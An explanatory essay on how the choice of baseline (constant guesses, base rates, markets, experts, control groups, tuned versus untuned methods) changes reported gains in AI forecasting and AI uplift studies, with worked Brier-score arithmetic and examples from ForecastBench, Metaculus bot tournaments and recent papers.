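# How the choice of baseline shapes claims about AI forecasting and AI uplift

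## What a baseline is and how it sets the size of a gain

A baseline is what evaluators compare an artificial intelligence (AI) system's result with. It may be a fixed rule, another model, a person, a group of people or, in an experiment, the participants who worked without the system. Baselines matter a great deal for claims about forecasting and uplift. A system forecasts well if it assigns good probabilities to events such as elections, company results or tomorrow's rain. Uplift is the effect of a system making its users more capable, so that a programmer finishes sooner or a novice gets further in a laboratory. Most of the systems in question are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. They can answer a question such as "Will the central bank cut rates in March?" with a probability between 0 and 100%.

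Claims about AI forecasting and AI uplift are both comparisons with a baseline, even when the baseline is left unstated. A forecasting system may be compared with a coin flip, a market price or a panel of experts. In a claim about uplift, people using AI may be compared with how they would have done with a search engine or with nothing. The choice of baseline changes the size of the gain and sometimes turns it into a loss.

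### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a set of probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 on that question if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong on every question scores 1. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

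A low Brier score can come from skill or from easy questions. Take a set of questions on which a share r of the events happen, and a forecaster who gives the same answer c to all of them. The average score works out as

r(1 − r) + (c − r)²

The second term is zero when c equals r, so the best constant answer is the base rate, the share of events that happen. If 30% of events happen, always answering 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and always answering 50% scores 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. If only 5% happened, always answering 5% would score just under 0.05, and a system that scored 0.15 would be doing worse than the base rate.

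The skill score deals with this by dividing one Brier score by another:

Skill score = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the system removes. A perfect system has a skill of 100%, one that ties with the baseline has zero, and one that does worse than the baseline has negative skill. Suppose a system scores 0.15 on questions where 30% of the events happen, and a market and an expert panel answered the same questions with the invented scores below.

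| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Skill of the system at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.25 | 40% |
| The base rate, 30% | 0.21 | 29% |
| A market price | 0.155 | 3% |
| A panel of experts | 0.14 | −7% |

The system never changed. All four percentages are correct, and a press release could quote any of them.

The system's error is 0.06 below that of the base rate, and the market's error is 0.055 below it. So anyone who could look up the market price could already get eleven twelfths of the system's improvement over the base rate. The system may well have made its forecasts from the news rather than from the market, but someone who can see the price still reduces their error by only 0.005 by using the system instead.

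Even "random guessing" is ambiguous. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents a forecasting benchmark called Prophet Arena, puts a random guess at 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes another benchmark, defines a random predictor as one that draws each probability uniformly between 0 and 1, which scores about 0.333. Flipping a coin to choose between 0% and 100% would average 0.5. Against these three baselines, the example system has a skill of 40%, 55% and 70%, respectively. Meteorologists use a more demanding baseline, the base rate, which they call climatology. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) follows this convention when scoring models on prediction-market questions.

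### A real change of sign

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) report results in which the sign of a model's skill depends on the baseline. They gave six language models the text of 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, an online prediction market, without search or market prices. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, the base rate scored 0.216, so these questions were about as lopsided as those in the example. Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest of the six models, scored 0.234, which is a skill of 6% against a constant 50% and −8% against the base rate. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is a skill of 23% to 27% against the constant 50% and 11% to 15% against the base rate. Li and colleagues had no market or expert forecasts for comparison, which they list as a limitation, so the lower half of the table above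 is blank for these models. We also can't infer much from these scores about a full forecasting system, which would at least be able to search.

How does a model with seven billion parameters lose to a single number? Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score gives the answer:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the frequencies with which events then occurred, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate questions with high event frequencies from questions with low ones. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the base rate, and depends only on the questions. Forecasting the base rate for every question gives zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty. A model beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability error. Qwen2.5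 7B's resolution was smaller than its reliability error, so it scored worse than the base rate.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the system because Li and colleagues compute the base rate from the outcomes of the same questions they score, and nobody knew that rate in advance. In the worked example, a forecaster who had estimated the base rate at 40% from older questions would have scored 0.22, and the system's skill against that baseline would have been 32% instead of 29%.

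The decomposition also shows why gains over a good market look small. Uncertainty cancels when two forecasters answer the same questions, so if the market is close to perfectly calibrated, a rival's lead equals its extra resolution minus its own calibration error. *Foresight Arena* concludes that such a lead is inherently small, on the order of 0.01 to 0.03. This range is a rough estimate from a discussion of how to set up a simulated leaderboard, and I would not rely on its exact bounds. Against the example's market score of 0.155, it would mean a skill of 6% to 19%. Reliably achieving that would be harder than beating a constant 50% forecast by 40%.

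Small leads also take a lot of data to establish. With 1,502 questions, the 95% interval around one Claude model's score of 0.186 ran from 0.176 to 0.196, so a lead of 0.005 over a market would be within the margin of error. Comparing two forecasters question by question reduces the uncertainty, because much of the difficulty they share cancels out. Li and colleagues could detect a gap of 0.009 between two Claude versions this way, but not a gap of 0.004 between two others.

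### Scores relative to other forecasters

Some forecasting sites build the baseline into the score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines two such measures, both based on the logarithmic score rather than the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Baseline score compares a forecast with equal probabilities on all outcomes, which means 50% each for a yes-or-no question. Matching those probabilities earns 0, and a perfect forecast earns 100. The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is the average difference between the forecaster's logarithmic score and each of the others', multiplied by 100, so the Peer scores on a question always sum to zero.

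If three people give probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that then happens, their peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. If the other two had instead said 85% and 90%, the first person's peer score for the same 80% forecast would have been about −9.

The flat guess is much easier to beat than the other participants are. Metaculus tells users to expect solidly positive scores against it even on difficult questions. In the site's figures up to November 2023, the median Baseline score on yes-or-no questions was +17, while the median peer score on questions with discrete outcomes was +2. A peer score of zero means only that a forecaster did as well as the average participant. The site's pooled forecast, a time-weighted median of all participants' forecasts, usually scores above zero because pooling cancels much of the noise in individual answers. A system can therefore have a positive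 peer score and still do worse than the pooled forecast.

### Baselines from weak to strong

Evaluators of forecasts draw on a fairly standard stock of baselines. In rough order of rising strength:

1. A constant guess, usually 50% on everything. A system that cannot beat this has nothing to offer on those questions.
2. The base rate, which tests whether a system can tell likely events from unlikely ones.
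3. A simple statistical rule. "Tomorrow will be like today" is one; another is an ARIMA model, which extends a series of numbers from its own recent values and errors.
4. A plain model: a language model that answers once, without search, tools or a second attempt. For an elaborate system built around the same model, this is the obvious thing to beat.
5. A market or a crowd. On a prediction market people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a contract that pays one dollar can serve as a probability. A crowd forecast pools many people's answers, often by taking the median.
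6. An expert individual, such as a superforecaster, someone whom the Good Judgment forecasting tournaments singled out for a top record.
7. An expert team, which pools or debates the forecasts of several such people.

This order is a rule of thumb, and some of its steps are more certain than others. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, treats general crowds as one human reference and superforecasters as a stronger one. ForecastBench, a benchmark for language models, includes both. It is less certain how a lone expert compares with a busy market, because only the market pools many people's judgments. Pooling is also the main reason to rank the team above the individual. A market price based on a handful of trades deserves less trust than one based on heavy trading.

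Plain models are the hardest baseline to rank. Qwen2.5 7B belongs on the fourth step of the list but did worse than a baseline on the second. Xu and colleagues report that language models working from a prompt alone can be less accurate than statistical baselines on series of numbers, and that small changes to the input can disrupt their forecasts. A baseline's position on the list is a guess about its strength that only its score on the questions at hand can confirm.

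### Simple baselines and weak baselines

A baseline is simple if it has few parts, needs little computation, and can be explained in a sentence, and it is weak if it scores poorly. Simple baselines are often weak, which is probably why people use the words interchangeably, but enough baselines are only one of the two that the distinction matters.

Numerical forecasting has the clearest examples. Xu and colleagues describe ARIMA and related models, now decades old, as strong baselines that need little compute. They also report that a tuned single-layer linear model matched many leading transformers, which are far larger neural networks designed for long-range forecasting. In another study they cite, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Simple methods are not best in general, however. The leading entries in M5, a large forecasting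 competition, relied heavily on combinations of models and on extra data.

A market price requires no modelling by the forecaster, who only copies down a number, yet it is among the hardest baselines to beat because traders have already done the work. A complex baseline can also be weak, such as an elaborate system with careless prompts or a model with billions of parameters that forecasts less accurately than a constant prediction. So an evaluation that includes only simple baselines may still be a severe test, and a sophisticated baseline doesn't make an evaluation rigorous if nobody tried to run it well.

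### Comparing methods and measuring a counterfactual

A researcher who has invented a forecasting method wants to know whether it is better than other methods, while a ministry thinking of buying a forecasting system wants to know what will change if its analysts get access to it. These questions need different baselines, but people regularly answer one with evidence for the other.

The researcher needs the strongest fair baseline, meaning one that answers the same questions from the same information and whose settings were tuned with comparable effort. Suppose a system of five cooperating language models beats an analyst's spreadsheet. The gain might come from the cooperation, but it might equally come from the underlying model or from a news search that any single model could have run. To separate these explanations, the researcher needs to compare the system with a good single model that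 has the same search.

The right baseline for the ministry is whatever its analysts would otherwise use. Suppose their error score is now 0.20 on questions that no market covers. With access to the system they reach 0.17, so access cuts their error by 0.03. They fall short of the system's own 0.15 because they override many of its forecasts. The expert panel's 0.14 is irrelevant if the ministry was never going to hire a panel. A second ministry, whose analysts already copy a market price that scores 0.155, would gain 0.005 by adopting all of the system's forecasts unchanged. It would do worse than it does now if its analysts overrode those forecasts as the first ministry's analysts did.

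Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes what people achieve, compared with a stated alternative.

Uplift = average result with access − average result with the alternative

No one can do a task with and without the system at the same time, so researchers use a randomized trial to estimate the difference it makes. They randomly assign participants to a group that gets the system or to a control arm that does not. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running such studies. The paper notes that "uplift" is misleading because some of the studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect" for the same reason. It also finds that organisations use "uplift" inconsistently: the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it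 to harmful use by bad actors, while OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model, with no human performance involved.

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, "baseline" can mean either a control group or a measurement of the same participants before they received the system, and the two are not equivalent. Suppose participants solve 40% of tasks on Monday without an AI assistant and 60% on Friday with one. Compared with their Monday score, the gain is 20 percentage points. If a control group also started at 40% and reached 55% through practice alone, the gain compared with that group is 5 points. Paskov and colleagues use "baseline" more narrowly, to mean a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time, and call the comparison group within one study a control condition. In the broader and more common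 usage, a control group is one kind of baseline.

Random assignment ensures that, apart from chance, the difference between the groups comes from access, as long as the control arm really has none, but it doesn't ensure that the control arm resembles life without the system. The specialists told Paskov and colleagues that practice varies widely, with some studies allowing the control arm basic internet search or non-AI tools and others providing human experts or alternative software. One of them noted that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so an estimate of Copilot's effect is always relative to some earlier tool. A study whose control arm has a search engine measures what a model adds to the internet, while one whose control arm has last year's model measures what the new release adds to the old one. The second gain can be close to zero even when the first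 is large.

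## What happens to a gain when the baseline is tuned as hard

A forecasting system built on a language model has many settings, including the wording of the prompt, the number of news articles the model reads, the number of answers to average and any adjustment to the final probability. Researchers tend to try many combinations for their own system and report the best, but run the baseline only once, without tuning it. This difference in effort creates a gap in scores even between two equally good methods, and some arithmetic gives its likely size.

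### What extra tries are worth

Take two identical methods. Every setting of either one gives a score from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A method that gets a single try can expect the average score. A method that gets n tries and keeps the best can expect to land above the average by

m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. For 20 tries, m is 1.87. So a researcher who tries 20 settings of one method and one setting of the other should expect a gap of about 1.9 points even if the two methods are equally good.

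The table keeps the new method at 20 tries and gives the baseline progressively more.

| Tries for the baseline | Baseline's expected best, in points above average | Expected gap | Chance that the new method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.87 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 87% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.00 | 50% |

The last column shows the new method's chance of winning. Each try is equally likely to score highest, so that chance equals the new method's share of all the tries. When the new method gets 20 tries and the baseline gets one, the chance is 20 out of 21.

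The first few tries at tuning the baseline matter most, and five are enough to remove more than 60% of the false gap. This assumes the tries are independent. Twenty prompts that differ by a word or two count as far fewer than 20 independent tries, while a search that builds on its best results may do better than 20 random draws.

The same effect lowers the new method's error on the Brier score. If scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of 0.005 and the untuned baseline scores 0.15, the best of 20 settings will score about 0.141. That gives the new method a skill score of 6% even though the two methods are equally good, which is nearly as large as the smallest lead over a good market that Foresight Arena describes as realistic.

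### Good settings and lucky settings

A spread of 1 point between settings may arise because some prompts are better than others, or because equally good prompts happened to suit the test questions to different degrees. A score of 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points from chance alone.

Scores usually vary between settings because of both real differences and noise, and the two variances add. Suppose the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the noise has one of 0.8. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1 point, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The best of 20 settings will still look 1.87 points better than average, but only 36% of that lead, or 0.67 points, can be expected to remain on new questions, because the other 1.20 points were luck.

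The two parts of the gain need different remedies. Testing on new questions removes the luck but leaves the 0.67 points, which benefit anyone who uses the tuned system. Those points are no evidence that the new method is better, though, because the baseline would probably have gained about as much from 20 tries of its own. Confirming that requires tuning the baseline. A live forecasting tournament, where nobody knows the answers in advance, protects very well against luck but does not correct for unequal tuning.

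Researchers can roughly estimate how much of the spread in scores comes from real differences between settings, rather than noise, by splitting the questions in half and ranking the settings on each half. The two rankings will be similar if the settings really differ, but if the spread is mostly noise, the winner on one half will be about average on the other.

In one example from Metaculus, the gain from tuning a prompt did not carry over to a live tournament. An automated search produced a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that beat the original prompt when Metaculus judged both by their closeness to the site's crowd forecast. In the live Fall 2025 tournament, on about 350 questions, the tuned prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the original averaged 4.71. Luck may not be the main explanation, because the search rewarded agreement with the crowd instead of accuracy, and some of the crowd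 forecasts may have been out of date.

### The winner's curse and a correction for it

Economists speak of a winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the prize the most. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, apply the idea to language-model tests in which researchers search for a good prompt on the same questions they use to report its score. The winning prompt's score on those questions is a fact about the past. A user wants to know something else:

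θ(B) = the expected score, on a new question, of whatever prompt a search with budget B returns

Zhang and colleagues simulated two systems whose prompts were all equally good, with a true average score of 59.6% on tests of 500 questions. One system always had three prompts to choose from. When the other also had three, its best score was 1.5 points too high. When it had 50, its best score was 4.0 points too high. That put it 2.5 points ahead of an equally good system, and it scored higher in 94.0% of the simulated comparisons.

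With 50 prompts against three, the counting rule from the table predicts that the larger search wins 50 times out of 53, or 94.3%. With ten against three, it predicts 77%, and the simulation gave 76.4%. The rule is less accurate when the two teams use separate sets of test questions, because an easy or hard set affects all of one team's prompts at once. In that case, with 100 prompts against five, the larger search won 87.6% of the time, while the rule predicts 95%.

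Zhang and colleagues' correction, which they call SIREN, begins after the search has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the search produced.
2. Take questions the search never used and split them at random into two parts.
3. Use one part to give each prompt a weight, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Score the weighted shortlist on the other part.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

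A further step is to estimate the margin of error by randomly reweighting the questions, which accounts for uncertainty in both the score and the choice of prompt. In the simulation, the corrected scores stayed within 0.4 points of the truth however many prompts there were. A simpler version of the same idea is to choose the prompt on one half of the questions and report its score on the other, although the result then depends on a single random split.

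The evidence from real models is weaker than the evidence from the simulation. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. Scoring the winning prompt on the same questions used to select it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. However, the reference is the score of a weighted shortlist of prompts, in which a prompt that scores 10 percentage points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the best prompt would exceed it even without luck.

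Zhang and colleagues also compared the score each method reported with the score that its chosen prompt earned on new questions. The average error was 0.22 points for reporting the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods correctly identified whether tuning had beaten the default in 165 of the 176 cases. The winner's curse was evidently mild in these runs, probably because real prompts differ in quality. In the simulation all prompts were equally good, so only luck determined the winner.

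### Comparisons that researchers ran again

The problem of weak baselines is older than language-model forecasting. In 2022, Ailing Zeng and colleagues showed that a one-layer linear model could match far larger transformers. In 2024, Mingtian Tan and colleagues removed the language model from several forecasting systems without losing accuracy. This kind of test, called an ablation, provides an unusually informative baseline because only the part in question changes. In a 2024 review of 76 papers claiming that a machine-learning method had outperformed a standard numerical one in fluid simulation, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim judged that 60 had used a weak baseline.

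The clearest recent case of re-tuning a baseline comes from language model training. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, and most developers use one called AdamW. Researchers have proposed many replacements that they say reach the same result sooner. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers after carefully tuning each one. Most of the claimed speedups over AdamW disappeared. Even the best alternatives were only modestly faster, and their advantage shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times the speed of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. That would let a developer reach the same result with about 9% less training, which would still be worth having on an expensive run.

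Under-tuned baselines were a major cause of the inflated claims, but not the only one. Some comparisons also stopped early, and the ranking of optimizers often changes before training ends. The benchmark covers only models up to 1.2 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear whether the advantage keeps shrinking as models get larger.

Optimizers suit this kind of comparison because a researcher can run all of them on the same data and count the training steps. Forecasting agents, which search for evidence and use tools over several steps, are harder to re-run from their published descriptions. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers that found large gaps in what researchers disclosed. None of the eight papers about agents reported the cost of running the models, and some didn't describe the scaffold, the program that gives a model search, tools,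 several attempts and a procedure to follow. A reader who doesn't know how many times a system called its model can't give a simpler method the same number of calls. Xu and colleagues decided not to rank systems across papers for this reason.

### Elaborate systems and weak simple ones

Most forecasting papers compare the elaborate system with simpler ones that use the same underlying model. This removes the largest confound, differences between models, but the simpler systems can still be poor baselines.

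*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that organizes evidence into a network of causes and effects. The system gives more weight to causes close to the event in question, discards overlapping chains of evidence, and blends what remains with the language model's own estimate. The paper compares the system with 13 baselines on three language models and reports better calibration, Brier scores and accuracy than existing methods.

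At least two of the thirteen baselines that Liu and colleagues use do worse than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. AutoCast, an older forecasting method, averages 0.327 over four sets of questions. The most direct baseline, which simply asks GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for a forecast, averages 0.269. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowers that to 0.246, so one change to the prompt removes 8.5% of the direct baseline's error. A paper could present an improvement of that size as the achievement of a new system.

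CHAIN may still work, but a percentage improvement over the direct prompt would be hard to interpret, and the number of baselines in a comparison is a poor guide to their strength. A constant 50% forecast would have been a useful addition to the thirteen baselines.

### Giving the simple method as many calls

Elaborate systems usually call a model several times for each question, and several calls are valuable even without any clever way of combining them. For any set of forecasts p₁ to pₖ on a question with outcome o, and with p̄ as their average,

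average of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + variance of the pᵢ

The left side is the typical Brier score of a single forecast, and the first term on the right is the score of the averaged forecast. Averaging therefore can't do worse than the typical single run, and the improvement equals the variance between runs. If s² is the variance of a single run around the model's average answer, the expected improvement from averaging k runs is (1 − 1/k)s². Two runs provide half of the possible improvement, five provide 80% and ten provide 90%.

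A compute-matched baseline gives a simple method as many model calls, or as much computation, as the elaborate one. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) provide such a baseline for their own system in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. Language models often give forecasts that contradict one another. For example, a model might give a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%, although the second event can't happen without the first.

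To fix this, Yuan and colleagues use one model to generate a set of related questions for each original question. A forecaster built on GPT-5.1, with web search, answers every question separately and outputs its reasoning. A smaller model trained on questions with known outcomes then takes all the forecasts and reasoning together and revises the probabilities. The test used 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, giving equal weight to the questions from prediction markets and those from datasets.

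The main result is a 9.3% cut in the Brier score. Each set contained 7.2 questions on average, so the system needed about seven runs of the forecaster for each original question. Yuan and colleagues therefore also averaged ten independent runs on the original question alone. In another test, they kept the trained model but gave it ten runs on the original question as input instead of runs on related questions.

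| Method | Brier score | Cut against a single run | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run of the forecaster | 0.1517 | – | – |
| Plain average of ten runs | 0.1417 | 6.6% | 70% |
| Trained model reading ten runs of one question | 0.1382 | 8.9% | 95% |
| Full method, reading related questions | 0.1375 | 9.3% | 100% |

Averaging, which requires no training and no related questions, accounts for 70% of the gain in accuracy. Against the ten-run average, the full method reduces the Brier score by 0.0042, or 2.9%, instead of 9.3%. Yuan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.21 for that difference, so a gap at least this large would occur about a fifth of the time if the two methods were equally accurate.

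The match isn't exact, because the average used ten runs of the forecaster while the full method used about seven but also had to write the related questions and run the trained model. More averaging wouldn't have closed the gap. The improvement from ten runs implies that s² is about 0.011, which means separate runs on the same question scatter by roughly 10 percentage points. Even unlimited runs would then lower the Brier score only to about 0.1406. The full method did better, at 0.1375, so the training probably adds something.

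In the third row, a trained model that never sees a related question does almost as well as the full method, and the difference is well within the noise. Removing the forecaster's written reasons, however, reduces the improvement over a single run from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the accuracy beyond plain averaging seems to come from a trained model that reads those reasons, and very little from the logical relations in the paper's title.

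Those relations matter for the paper's other claim, that the method makes forecasts more consistent. The full method cut contradictions by 86% among forecasts that should add up to 100%, while averaging ten runs, the compute-matched baseline, cut them by 42%. The difference is statistically significant, so the comparison weakens the consistency claim much less than the accuracy claim.

### Corrections to the final probability

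Correcting forecasts after they are made is also a form of tuning, and a researcher can easily apply it to only one side of the comparison. The usual correction, called Platt scaling, multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a number and may add a constant. A multiplier above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and one below 1 pulls them toward it.

Yuan and colleagues included Platt scaling among their baselines and found that it made the Brier score 1.7% worse. But they took the multiplier, √3, which turns a forecast of 70% into one of 81%, from earlier work instead of fitting it to their own training questions. That much stretching was wrong for this forecaster. A fitted multiplier could have come out below 1, and it would have been the better-tuned baseline. The loss from this omission may be small, because they also tried several ways of pulling forecasts towards a common value, and the best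 of those that act on single forecasts improved the score by only 1.6%. Metaculus found that recalibrating bots from two seasons of its 2025 tournaments improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, which is more than the whole gain of Yuan and colleagues' system, but those were different bots on different questions, and they were probably already worse calibrated.

Correcting only one side's forecasts can reverse a comparison. In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues reported that their language-model forecaster had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. Before Platt scaling, the model's score was 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's. The crowd's forecasts received no such correction.

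### Scaffolds in live tournaments

In the first four seasons of Metaculus's tournaments for forecasting bots, elaborate scaffolds showed little benefit, and a bot's performance depended mainly on its underlying model. Simple bots that gave a leading model a single prompt finished in the top five, ahead of systems that had taken far more work to build. A weaker model might well have done better with a scaffold than without one, but a competitor could improve more by switching to a stronger model.

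By Fall 2025, 34 of 39 bot makers in Metaculus's survey said they used a leading model. Scaffolded bots began to outscore plain ones only once leading models were this common. The top five scaffolded bots beat plain bots running the same model by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. On a yes-or-no question, 8 points is roughly the difference between giving 60% and 65% to something that then happens. Metaculus estimates that plain bots improve by about 0.9 points a month as new models come out, so the scaffolds were worth about six to twelve months of model progress. Metaculus's Pro Forecasters were still ahead of the bots in May 2026.

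This is better evidence for scaffolds than most papers offer, because the questions were live and the plain bots were competent. Metaculus's standard plain bots read recent news and combine five forecasts, which already gives them about 80% of the possible gain from averaging. More averaging alone is therefore unlikely to explain a lead of 5 to 11 points.

The typical benefit is probably smaller, for two reasons. First, the range describes the five best bots, chosen after the results were in, so the winner's curse applies to them. How much of their lead was luck is unclear, but the ranking can't be all luck, because the best open-source bot finished ninth that season and ranked tenth during the next spring's season. Second, the bots didn't use equal amounts of compute. Prize winners made a median of about 28 model calls per question, divided among research, forecasting, criticism and combining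 answers, compared with 7 for the other bots. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the bottom half spent about $0.50. A plain bot with the same budget could have run more searches, and bots that used more sources of research tended to score higher.

The survey also shows that it is hard to tell when two systems have received equal effort. Hours of development had almost no correlation with the score (r = 0.08). Some of the ten best bots took less than 40 hours to build, while others took more than four months of full-time work. One developer lost 80 points on a single question because of a unit error, and about 150 more by missing ten questions. An afternoon spent checking a baseline for such errors may do more to make a comparison fair than weeks of trying different prompts.

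### When the default is the right baseline

Developers of a new method can reasonably reply that most people run software with its default settings. If users of the old method never tune it, the untuned version is the right baseline, because a comparison with a tuned version doesn't show what those users would gain by switching.

The reply is strongest where users can't tune. A company forecasting whether its own projects will finish on time may have only a few past projects to learn from, and picking the best of twenty prompts on a dozen outcomes would mostly select for luck. A method that works well without tuning is valuable there, and tuning both sides would hide its advantage. The reply is much weaker for optimizers. A laboratory about to spend millions on a training run has strong reason to search for good settings first, so a speedup over a badly tuned AdamW is of no use to it.

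How much the new method was tuned also matters. If both methods run on their defaults, the comparison is fair and shows which one works better out of the box. If the developers tuned the new method and ship it with the tuned settings, users benefit as long as the tuning carries over to their own questions. But the result then compares two products and doesn't show that the idea behind the new one is better.

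Zhang and colleagues' θ(B) lets us state these claims together. A default is the setting at a tuning budget of zero. Plotting both methods' performance against the budget would show which is better without tuning, which is better after equal tuning, and how much tuning the old method needs to catch up. Their results also show that tuning doesn't always help. On the mathematics questions, the prompt optimizer DSPy, with the largest budget, raised one small model, Qwen2.5 3B, from 24.9% to 30.2% but barely changed several others. Random search did worse. The best prompt it found for Llama 3.1 scored 23.3%, below the default prompt's 24.4%.

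"The default" can be ambiguous. In the same experiments, the default for the model Phi-3.5 scored 26.3% on mathematics in the DSPy set-up and 19.2% in the random-search set-up. A developer could make a gain look about seven points larger by using the lower score as the untuned baseline.

Some improvements to the baseline are also easy enough that users could adopt them as soon as they heard of them. If an organization now asks a language model for a single forecast, that is the right baseline for measuring what a new system would change. But before paying for that system, the organization should find out how well the average of ten forecasts from its present model performs.

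## Forecasting benchmarks scored against market prices

When a prediction market already covers a question, copying the market price takes even less work than averaging ten forecasts. ForecastBench, the benchmark that Yuan and colleagues used, includes the price in the prompt for many of the systems it tests. A high score for one of these systems may owe more to the people who set the price than to the system. To find out, we need to know what score copying the price would have earned.

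### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies forecasting methods, runs ForecastBench and publishes a new set of questions every two weeks. All of them concern events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. The sets had 1,000 questions when Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench*. They now have 500, in two equal halves:

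- Dataset questions come from templates that software fills in from regularly updated records, such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. One question asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a coming month than its recent average. Forecasters answer for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.
- Market questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and forecasters give one probability for each. Metaculus has no trading, so its "price" is the pooled forecast of its users.

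The institute fixes each question set ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey human forecasters. The market price in the prompt is therefore usually about ten days old when a system submits its forecast.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) describes two main leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard tracks unmodified models, which get neither tools nor the market price. The Tournament leaderboard accepts any system, including those with search, extra training or several models combined, and its entrants receive the market price. It also includes the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters, who answered once, in July 2024, and saw prices too. People usually quote market scores from the Tournament leaderboard.

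### From squared error to the Brier Index

Forecasters on the leaderboard have answered different questions, some much harder than others, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. For market questions, ForecastBench uses the market's own error as the measure of difficulty:

1. Take the forecaster's squared error on a question.
2. Subtract the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.
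3. Average these differences over all the forecaster's questions. A negative average means that the forecaster did better than the price.
4. Add C, the market's average squared error over all the benchmark's resolved market questions.
5. Convert the result to the Brier Index, (1 − √score) × 100.

Without the adjustment, the superforecasters would look worse than the market, although they beat it on the questions they answered. On the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, their Brier score is 0.0830 and the market's is 0.1003, an average difference of −0.0173. In August 2026, the market's score C was 0.0769, which is better than the superforecasters' unadjusted 0.0830. The adjustment adds their average difference to C, which gives them a score of 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596 and an index of 75.6.

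Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did on them, allowing for differences in the forecasters' skill. The overall score is the average of the two halves.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can tell what a Brier score of 0.086 means. A perfect forecaster gets 100, one who always answers 50% gets 50, and one who is certain and wrong every time gets 0. The index isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is always on the right side of 50%, but scores only 51.

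The square root also makes equal improvements in Brier score look unequal. Cutting the score from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 1.6 points to the index, while cutting it from 0.03 to 0.02 adds 3.2. On a single question, the index would also reward someone who believes 70% for answering 100%, a problem that a reader pointed out and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. This doesn't affect the leaderboard's ranking, because the institute averages the squared errors before taking the root.

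### The score for copying the price

A forecaster who submitted the due-date price on every question would have an average difference of zero and an index of (1 − √C) × 100. With C = 0.076935, the index is 72.26. Dominus (2026) calculated this figure in *The Copier Line*, a forum post analysing 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. The post is pseudonymous and unreviewed, but its code is public and its main figures are easy to check.

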